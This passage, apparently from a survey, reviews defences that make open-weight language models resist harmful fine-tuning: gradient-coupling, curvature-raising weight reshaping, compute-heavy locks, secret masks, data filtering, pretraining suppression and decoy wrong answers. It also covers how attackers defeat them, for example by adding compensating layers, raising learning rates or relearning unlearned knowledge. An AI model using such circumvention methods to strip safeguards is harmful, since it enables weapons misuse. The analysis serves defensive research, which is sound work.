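$D_c$ contains ordinary tasks, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ is low when learning from $D_h$ would harm performance on them.

SEAM creates this link through gradients. It trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and capability losses point in opposing directions. A small harmful training step of size $\eta$ changes the capability loss by approximately

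$$-\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_c \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_h.$$

If the gradients oppose each other, their dot product is negative and the capability loss rises. Suppose the harmful gradient is $(2, 1)$, the capability gradient is $(-1, -1)$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. The attacker's step changes the weights by $(-0.2, -0.1)$, which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and raises the capability loss by about 0.3. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it combines self-destruction with some anchoring. It assumes that the attacker follows the harmful gradient and that the two gradients stay opposed as the weights move, although both change with every step.

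SDD uses its training examples to link harmful fine-tuning to a loss of general ability. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, harmless text about something else, so a request for help with a crime might get a paragraph about gardening. Someone who later trains the model to give harmful answers has to undo this habit, and the designers intend that to damage the model's ability to follow instructions in general. The link is less direct than in SEAM because nothing in SDD's loss function requires general ability to fall when the habit disappears. SDD depends on the assumption that the model can't learn to answer harmful prompts directly without unlearning how to follow other instructions.

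Self-destruction also puts honest users at risk, because they may unknowingly have a few harmful examples in their data. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that TAR users must keep hazardous material out of their training data or risk getting a poor model. A defence triggered by very little harmful training would stop more attackers but also ruin more honest users' models.

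## Reshaping weights so that fine-tuning is slow

Anchoring and self-destruction defences rely on guessing something about the attack, such as which harmful data the attacker will use or where the training will push the weights. A developer can avoid guessing by making the model hard to train on anything. The aim is to change the weights so that the outputs stay the same but gradient training either becomes very slow or *diverges*, meaning that the loss shoots up and the model stops working. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such defence, SpecDef, and proves that an informed attacker can undo it.

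### Why steep losses force small steps

A training step follows the gradient at the current weights, but the gradient changes as the weights move. *Curvature* is the rate at which it changes. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ is $L$-smooth if

$$\lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\rVert \le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for any two settings of the weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The smoothness constant $L$ therefore limits how sharply the loss can curve. It is at least as large as the largest singular value of the *Hessian*, the table of the loss's second derivatives.

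Suppose the loss for a single weight $w$ is $\tfrac12Lw^2$. Its gradient is $Lw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1-\eta L)w$. A learning rate of $1/L$ is safe, but if $\eta$ is greater than $2/L$, every step moves $w$ farther from the minimum and training diverges.

One steep direction is enough to slow progress in all the others. For two weights $a$ and $b$ with loss $\tfrac12(La^2+b^2)$, the steepness in $a$ limits the learning rate to about $1/L$, so each step shrinks $b$ by only a fraction $1/L$. Halving $b$ takes about 69 steps when $L$ is 100 and about 6,900 when $L$ is 10,000.

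Accelerated methods reduce this penalty by carrying over some of the movement from earlier steps. On a bowl-shaped loss, Nesterov's method has the best rate possible for a method that uses only gradients. It comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum after

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2L\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. If they are a distance of 1 apart and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this gives 19 steps for $L=2$ and 1,999 for $L=20{,}000$. So 10,000 times the curvature means about 100 times the steps. For ordinary gradient descent on a loss without the bowl shape, the corresponding number grows with $L^2$.

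Both formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so an attack may need fewer. They make it plausible that raising $L$ slows fine-tuning, but only experiments can show how much it slows a particular run.

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to delay an attacker. A defender could leave the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and extremely hard to find. Moving the weights farther from the attacker's goal doesn't help much, because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

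### How SpecDef works

Raising curvature directly would mean controlling a Hessian with billions of rows and columns. Rosati and colleagues found a shortcut through the weight matrices. Parts of the Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network. They proved that

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c\,\sigma_1(B).$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value. The factor $c$ is the product of one singular value of $A$, one of $C$, and two cosines that measure how closely the main directions of the three matrices align. Multiplying $\sigma_1(B)$ by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 1,000. If either pair of directions is perpendicular, its cosine is zero and the bound gives no guarantee, so SpecDef scales several singular values in several layers.

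Scaling a matrix would normally ruin the model. SpecDef prevents this by adding a compensating layer. It decomposes a matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ and forms a diagonal matrix $T$ with the multiplier $\alpha$ in the first few positions and 1 in the rest. The new matrix and the compensating layer are

$$W' = UT\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = UT^{-1}U^\top,$$

so that $CW'=W$. The earlier example matrix, with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, has singular values 3 and 1. Multiplying the larger one by 1,000 gives

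$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1500.5&1499.5\\1499.5&1500.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.5005&-0.4995\\-0.4995&0.5005\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,0)$ becomes $(1500.5, 1499.5)$ and then $(2,1)$, the same output $W$ gave. But adding 0.001 to the top left entry of $C$ changes the output by about 1.5, whereas the same change to $W$ would have changed it by only 0.001. A training step of ordinary size can therefore move the outputs far from their correct values.

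To choose $\alpha$, the defender finds the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns, since updates at lower rates are too small to have any numerical effect. If that rate is one millionth, a multiplier of about a million should leave no learning rate that is both stable and useful. The calculation runs once before release and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

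### When training diverges

SpecDef hardly affects what the model can do. With multipliers of up to a billion, scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by at most one point.

In most experiments, the researchers scaled the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers and ran every attack three times. They counted the steps until the model either scored above 60% on the attacker's task or doubled in perplexity. They treated the doubling as divergence, and a model that collapses in this way counts as a successful defence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so it doubles when the loss rises by about 0.69.

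The table shows how long the attacks took without SpecDef, across several learning rates, and the smallest multiplier tested at which every run diverged.

| Model and attack | Steps without SpecDef | Multiplier at which all runs diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning hazardous biology | 26–120 | 2,500 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training on harmful answers | 40–293 | 1,000,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b, LoRA | 193–580 | 10,000 |

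The researchers tested no values between 10,000 and 1,000,000 on harmful answers, so the real threshold for that attack may be much lower than 1,000,000.

Setting the multiplier too low can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, training on harmful answers took 293 steps on the unprotected Llama model. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after 33 steps on average with a harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one of the three diverged. On gpt-oss-20b, the same multiplier cut the average from 580 steps to 16. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up common optimizers, which turn gradients into weight changes, as long as the steps stay stable. A developer would have to test the multiplier on each model before release.

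The researchers also tried three optimizers designed to handle curvature. The best learned faster at a multiplier of 1,000 than on the unprotected model, but every run diverged at 100,000.

SpecDef also resisted fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from which the researchers had erased nudity. After LoRA training meant to bring it back, a detector counted 311 instances of nudity without further protection and 128 with an earlier defence. It counted none with SpecDef, though a generator that no longer worked would also score zero.

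### Ten earlier defences

For comparison, the researchers attacked ten earlier defences against relearning hazardous biology. The table gives the average number of steps before a model scored 60% on WMDP-Bio, for some of these defences at three of the five learning rates tested. ELM, RMU and NPO-SAM are unlearning methods, and SpecDef was applied on top of ELM.

| Defence | Score before attack (%) | Lowest rate | Second lowest | Highest rate |
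|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not within 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not within 510 | 40 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | Not within 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

Many of the defences held up only at the lowest learning rate, where TAR's score had risen to just 30.7% after 510 steps. An attacker can choose a higher rate, and the same defences then failed within tens of steps, or a few hundred at most. A model whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of its training data lasted 126 steps at the highest rate.

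SpecDef's runs had all diverged by the first measurement, at ten steps, leaving the models performing at or below chance. This is strong evidence that the defence works against attackers who use ordinary training methods, but the theory describes slow progress rather than divergence. It predicts that training would still work at a low enough learning rate, only very slowly, and the defence relies on such rates being too small to have any effect.

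### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues don't hide the compensating layers, and they acknowledge that an attacker who recognises these layers can reverse SpecDef. Two theorems in their paper limit what any disguise could achieve.

The first result is that a defender can raise curvature, measured by the Hessian's largest singular value, without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This assumes that the inputs have bounded size and that the network's nonlinear parts, along with their first two derivatives, do not stretch distances by much. Extending the result to transformers requires further conditions, for instance on how the model normalizes its activations.

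The second theorem gives the price of undoing such a change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the network's $n$ weight matrices. An attacker can lower it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers, without changing what the model computes. If $M$ is 1,000,000, then $k=2$ lowers it to 1,000 at a cost of $n$ extra layers, and $k=3$ lowers it to 100 at a cost of $2n$.

This favours the attacker. The defender can raise the multiplier with no extra effort, but the attacker's effort grows slowly in response. Raising $M$ from a million to a trillion only increases the $k$ needed to reach 100 from 3 to 6. The theorem also gives an amount of effort that is always enough for the attack, so an easier attack may exist.

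The researchers ran two experiments to measure what it takes to make training work again. After they reshaped a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one extra layer was enough at a multiplier of 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. The model then relearned the hazardous biology in 30 to 130 steps.

Reshaping every layer made the attack require more memory and time. SpecDef itself enlarged SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model, from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters as the protected model had, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million required about ten times as many. At the largest overhead reported, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time for a training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A single ordinary graphics processor can handle this because the model is so small. For a model with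 hundreds of billions of parameters, a tenfold increase would prevent many more people from running the attack.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the theorems apply to any method that works by maximizing the time harmful training takes. That seems too broad, because the proofs cover only methods that raise the model's curvature by changing its weights while preserving its function. A defence that makes each training step take more compute, or removes knowledge the attacker needs, requires a separate argument.

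### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues distinguish *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from *security*, where somebody is. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may weaken its refusals by accident. SpecDef could prevent this damage because the company has no reason to study the defence or add layers to get around it. Someone who wants help with a weapon might do both, and the theorems show that slow convergence gives no guarantee against a person with enough skill and computing power. The researchers suggest looking for security elsewhere, such as in hardware that verifies what software is running or in encryption that permits only certain computations.

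The safety case for SpecDef also has a serious weakness, which the SpecDef paper acknowledges, because the method blocks training on all data. It would protect the company's refusals by making the customer-service model impossible to train. That might suit a developer who wants people to run and inspect a model but not adapt it. For most users of open weights, it would remove much of the benefit.

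### Making each training step more expensive

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to lock weights that works even when the attacker knows the method. They argue that algebraic changes that preserve the model's outputs follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse. Changes found through training might be harder to reverse, they argue, but the defender then has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent fails.

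The test used a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run found weights that had very high curvature and also preserved the network's outputs, even though simple rescaling can produce such weights.

Their own method, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A running model can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. Training has to keep them, or compute them again, to obtain the gradient. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block, which normally consists of a few wide matrices, with a long chain of thin layers:

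$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha_i U_i\,\sigma\big(V_i\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big).$$

$U_i$ and $V_i$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales its input and $\alpha_i$ is a learned number. The chain has about as many parameters as the block it replaces, but it produces far more activations. For activations with $d$ numbers each, the memory needed to train these blocks grows roughly in proportion to $d/r$, which is 32 when $d$ is 1,024 and $r$ is 32.

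The developer first trains each chain to imitate its original block, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. Because the match is imperfect, Qwen3-0.6B's MMLU accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.8%, and its score on an easy science test fell from 55.9% to 50.7%. SpecDef loses much less. The chains are also slower because their layers must run one after another. With custom software, the deepest version of Qwen3-8B took between 1.22 and 2.35 times as long as the original to process its input.

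To test the lock, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked small models on Wikipedia text. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. Recomputing activations to save memory also adds a third to the locked model's computation, so it needs at least 6.4 times as much to reach the same loss. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss. Total processor time differed by a factor of 109, but that includes inefficiencies that better software could reduce.

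The theorem on singular values does not apply to the extra computation that DLR-Lock adds to each step, because that computation comes from the architecture rather than curvature. The 4.8-fold difference in tokens is less certain to hold, since it depends on the training methods the researchers tried. In their tests, freezing the new layers or using LoRA did not make fine-tuning efficient again.

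The researchers consider converting the chains back into ordinary blocks the most important attack, and found that it takes about as much training as locking the model. Locking Qwen3-0.6B took roughly three billion tokens of text, very little compared with the trillions that developers now use for pretraining. Recovery works best with text similar to the developer's own data, which an attacker may lack. But if one capable group unlocked the model and shared it, no one else would need to repeat the training.

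A sixfold increase also matters little when the attack is cheap. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and at 6.4 times that price it would still cost less than $1.30. The lock would be a larger obstacle to teaching a model a large amount of new knowledge. It applies to any training data, so it raises costs for honest users too.

### Keeping part of the training secret

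Private Mask Pre-Training builds protection into a model from the start of training. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 70% of a new model's weights by gradient size after a short warm-up. They trained only those weights and left the other 30% at their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the list of trained ones, called the *mask*. Authorised users receive the mask and train only the selected weights.

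This argument also relies on curvature. Long training should leave the loss fairly flat along the selected weights, but it may still be steep along the untouched ones. A user without the mask changes both groups, which should damage the model.

Wang and colleagues present a proof that such a step raises the original loss on average, but the proof has a gap. The untouched weights were never optimized, so their gradient need not be zero, and changing them could lower the loss. They acknowledge in their proof sketch that this part of the change in loss could be positive or negative. For a small enough step, it outweighs the curvature term that their conclusion depends on.

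In the experiments, the private mask weakened fine-tuning, but the masked model still learned a great deal. On a sentiment test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with TinyLlama's design scored 83.1% after ordinary pretraining and full fine-tuning, and 76.0% with the private mask. On a question-answering test, the scores were 79.4% and 63.8%. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored about 51% on each test, where guessing gives 50%.

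The same starting scores make it impossible to tell whether masking preserves ability, as Sakamoto and colleagues also observe. The models had been trained on only about 160 million tokens, so they had not developed much ability that masking could damage.

It is unclear whether the theorem covers this method. The proof does not apply directly, because the method trains a model from scratch instead of altering a finished one. But the method is meant to work through curvature, and nobody has tested it against an attack that targets curvature. The mask is a more immediate weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reliably identify the trained weights, because gradient sizes in the two groups overlap. But their comparison leaves out the near-zero values, which belong mostly to one group, and they report no serious attempt to recover the mask.

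### Slowing only harmful training

Honest users would lose much less if the developer could raise curvature only for harmful data. Rosati and colleagues propose this as future work and suggest linking particular kinds of data to particular singular values, but they haven't built or tested this defence.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues) works out a simpler version for linear models. It uses the Hessian's *condition number*, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high, because the steep directions limit the step size and the flat ones then need many steps. The defender wants a high ratio for the harmful task and a low one for ordinary tasks.

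In a model with two features, a single change can raise the condition number for harmful data and lower it for ordinary data. Suppose the Hessian has diagonal entries of 1 and 1 for harmful data, and 1 and 10,000 for ordinary data. Shrinking the second feature to a hundredth of its size divides the second entry by 10,000 in both Hessians. The condition number then rises from 1 to 10,000 for harmful data and falls from 10,000 to 1 for ordinary data. If both kinds of data had the same Hessian, every rescaling would affect them equally, so the overlap between harmful and ordinary activations in language models is a problem here too.

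The analysis by Zheng and colleagues gives no reason to think selective control would be exempt from the theorem. It would still work by reshaping weights, and an attacker who can retrain the whole network could reshape them again. Selective control would probably improve safety, because honest users could keep fine-tuning a model that is harder to damage by accident.

*Gradient Immunity* pursues selective protection differently, by trying to stop harmful examples from producing any gradient. Undoing high curvature would therefore not help an attacker. The layer it adds kept separating harmful from harmless examples during further harmless training, although the boundary between them shifted. According to the paper, the protection fails when some harmful examples get past the block and supply gradients. An attacker who chooses the training data can keep looking for such examples.

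## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers may do better to limit what a model learns than to lock its parameters. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. An attacker can still teach the model that capability, so the protection depends on how hard it is to teach.

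### Why unlearning is shallow

Unlearning tries to produce the same ignorance after pretraining, but fine-tuning can undo it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports using gradient ascent, training that raises the prediction loss on chosen text, to make the model Yi-6B forget some material. Its score on that material fell from 78.90 to 0.00. The knowledge seemed to be gone, since neither jailbreaks nor other prompting tricks recovered it. Fine-tuning then brought the score back to 78.21.

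A model could have learned the material again during that fine-tuning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) avoids this problem by leaving the answer out of the new training text. A model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books could no longer produce the name Hermione Granger, but it did so again after fine-tuning on text that covered other characters and never mentioned her. In *BLUR* (2025), unlearned models likewise regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general text. Since that text did not contain the knowledge, the weights must have kept it.

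*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with an ideal model retrained without the unwanted material. The ideal model should recover none of that material when fine-tuned on harmless data. Filtering the data before pretraining aims to produce such a model from the start.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest open test of this idea, using a two-stage filter. The first stage, which takes little compute, checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents from 0 to 1 and rejects any that score above roughly 0.01, so borderline documents are removed too.

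On a labelled test set, the word list alone caught 98% of the documents about hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. The classifier is meant to recover some of the documents flagged by mistake. Running both stages on all the data took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ needed to train a model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. For the "strong filter" model, they dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the first dataset and 9% of the second. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier to decide which flagged documents in the second dataset to keep, so they dropped only 5% of that dataset. They repeated some of the remaining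 text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing scores 25% on all three versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, without easily guessed questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, answer options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
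| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The scores in the first row overstate the filtered models' knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, higher than either filtered model. Three other language models answered nearly a third of the questions correctly when shown only the answer options, and the second row excludes those questions. For the third row, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each answer when it could not see the others. On this test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

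The general scores hardly changed. But these were modest models, trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72.4%. A stronger model might infer more from what the filter missed.

### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the researchers' figures for earlier defences. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. Unlike unlearned models, the filtered models therefore pass the relearning test.

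The attack required little compute in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, whereas training one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands, and they expect getting good data to be the bigger obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. However, nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to work. Resistance also depends a lot on the attack. In the SpecDef experiments, the filtered model lasted only 126 steps.

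Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. In larger models, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more, relative to other tasks, and that performance was harder to restore.

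Filtering does not help when the attacker can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

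How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can find the right paper already has its information, so a model that only repeats it adds little. A model could add more by explaining or combining several papers, which multiple-choice questions about one abstract do not measure.

### Suppression during pretraining

A filter discards the hazardous documents. Glarou and Jaggi use some of them as negative examples. Their method, DETER, alternates ordinary pretraining on the filtered text with occasional steps of gradient ascent on the removed text. In simplified form, the extra step is

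$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_F(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the prediction loss on the removed documents, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign means that the step makes the model worse at predicting those documents. One such step follows every 50 ordinary ones.

The experiments use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it for tests to detect, and because a closely related field, biology, can be checked for collateral damage. Glarou and Jaggi ranked educational web pages by medical content, removed the top fifth of the text and used the top twentieth for suppression. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens that took.

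| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× |

At the largest model size, suppression raised the prediction loss on general text by only 0.01 compared with an unfiltered model. The increase was larger on biology text, but not much larger than the increase from filtering alone.

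Before the attack, the largest unlearned model did worse on medical questions than the model with suppression, yet restoring its medical knowledge took about one-fourteenth as much text. A model's performance at release is evidently a poor guide to how quickly the knowledge can be restored.

The ratio of 20 is impressive, but the amounts of data behind it are tiny. Two million tokens is 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and every filtered model eventually caught up with the unfiltered one. By the end of a longer attack, the advantage on medical questions over a finer filter, which removes individual medical words, had disappeared. The trend with size is encouraging, but it comes from four small models, each pretrained once, and from a subject that is not itself dangerous.

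### Why removing information guarantees nothing by itself

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, explain how ignorance and quick learning can go together. They measure what a model reveals by *mutual information*,

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $Z$ is the model's output or internal representation, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty. The mutual information is zero when knowing $Z$ doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $Y$. This is a demanding standard, because no method of decoding $Z$ can then predict $Y$ better than the best guess made without it.

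Their counterexample is a model with one weight, $a$. The input $X$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, the correct answer is $Y = X$, and the model outputs $Z = aX$. Suppose the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac12(a-1)^2,$$

and its gradient at $a = 0$ is $-1$. A single training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and from then on every answer is correct.

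Perfect filtering would not prevent this. A developer could start with $a = 0$ and train other parts of the model on safe data only. The weights would then be independent of the hazardous dataset, but the model would still recover in one step because its input is already in a form that makes the task easy. A language model trained without hazardous biology still has general biology, chemistry and the ability to read papers, all of which might make the missing subject easier to learn.

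In a second example, where the output is $abX$, gradient descent can fail to recover the answer at all. Releasing the model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ allows recovery in one step, as before, but releasing it with both weights at zero makes the gradient zero, so gradient descent never changes them. Neither version contains any information about the answer, so a guarantee of slow recovery needs some limit on how the model can learn, in addition to a measurement of the information it contains.

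Rosati and colleagues also retested the Deep Ignorance models after rescaling their attention weights. Like SpecDef, this changed how the models train without changing their outputs. In a short attack on WMDP-Bio, the strong-filter model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training examples, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. After rescaling, the strong-filter model reached 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

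They conclude that the resistance reported for Deep Ignorance is an artefact of how the weights happen to be scaled, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the theorem. On questions held back from the attack, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the ordinary unfiltered model 60.0%. Part of the gap therefore remained, although with three runs each, the remaining difference could be noise. The paper doesn't report whether a favourable rescaling would also have sped up the attack on the unfiltered model. The attack lasted 293 steps, far short of 10,000. In their discussion, the researchers more cautiously describe the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

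### Subjects that are hard to filter

Filtering has had mixed results outside these experiments. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how, so the failures are hard to explain. Narrow scientific topics also seem harder to filter out than whole fields.

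Filtering training data does little to prevent toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to malicious fine-tuning, and it was more likely to comply when the prompt included examples of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that developers can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. Some exposure to bad behaviour may also help a model learn to avoid it.

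Some abilities are both useful and dangerous. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Biology has a milder version of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their general biology score because it overlaps so much with WMDP-Bio, and a vaccine researcher would want much of what the filter removes. It is also unclear whether a capable model could infer hazardous facts from the harmless ones that the filter lets through.

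### Teaching the model false answers

A developer could also replace the filtered knowledge with errors. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous biology papers with mistakes, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and added them to the last stage of training. The false papers slightly slowed later relearning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other measures they did not help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not form a coherent false belief.

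Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, takes a different approach, which also works on models that have already finished pretraining. The model keeps its knowledge and learns to give false answers only after someone has removed its refusals. The attack in question is a weight edit that deletes the activation direction on which refusals depend. During training, the defender simulates this edit and minimizes

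$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta).$$

The first term trains $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$, the model after the simulated attack, to give fluent answers with a critical error. The other two terms apply to the model as released, preserving its refusals and keeping its answers to harmless questions close to the original model's. A second stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

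A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn this conditional behavior. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed phrase, either with or without the simulated attack. The model trained with the simulation produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. For the model trained without it, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%.

In the main tests, seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that would make the procedure fail. The table compares three of them with undefended versions under the same kind of attack. The last column gives the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could assemble a fully usable procedure by sampling many answers and combining them.

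| Model | Flawed answers, undefended (%) | Flawed answers, defended (%) | Usable procedure from many answers, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 | 8 |
| gemma-4-31B | 2 | 86 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 51 | 63 |

A language model judge gave most of these verdicts. A human expert confirmed 86% of the flaws it had flagged in a sample but also found flaws it had missed. Adjusting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it stayed positive.

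The defence protects against people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and have no better source. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak does not trigger the false answers because it doesn't edit the weights. When Russinovich fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on hazardous answers from an unprotected model, flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. Fine-tuning on deliberately falsified answers brought no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the unprotected model's answers. The defence also assumes that the developer has never published an unprotected version, which rules out most models already released.

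False answers about dangerous procedures can be dangerous, because a procedure that fails to make a weapon may still injure the person attempting it or others nearby. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the undefended models' naturally flawed answers.

The errors also spread to subjects outside the training set. Attacked models gave more flawed answers to harmful requests in those subjects, which may be welcome, but gpt-oss-20b also gave more wrong answers about ordinary laboratory protocols, even before any attack. People often share altered copies of open-weight models, so someone who downloads one for innocent reasons could get confident falsehoods with no warning. Russinovich has released none of the defended models and thinks any release would need a clear warning, from which attackers would also learn what to expect.

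## How the defences fare in independent tests

A defender has to settle on one defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then choose how to fine-tune it and for how long. A test therefore has to cover attacks that the defence's designers did not run, the simplest of which is their own attack with longer training.

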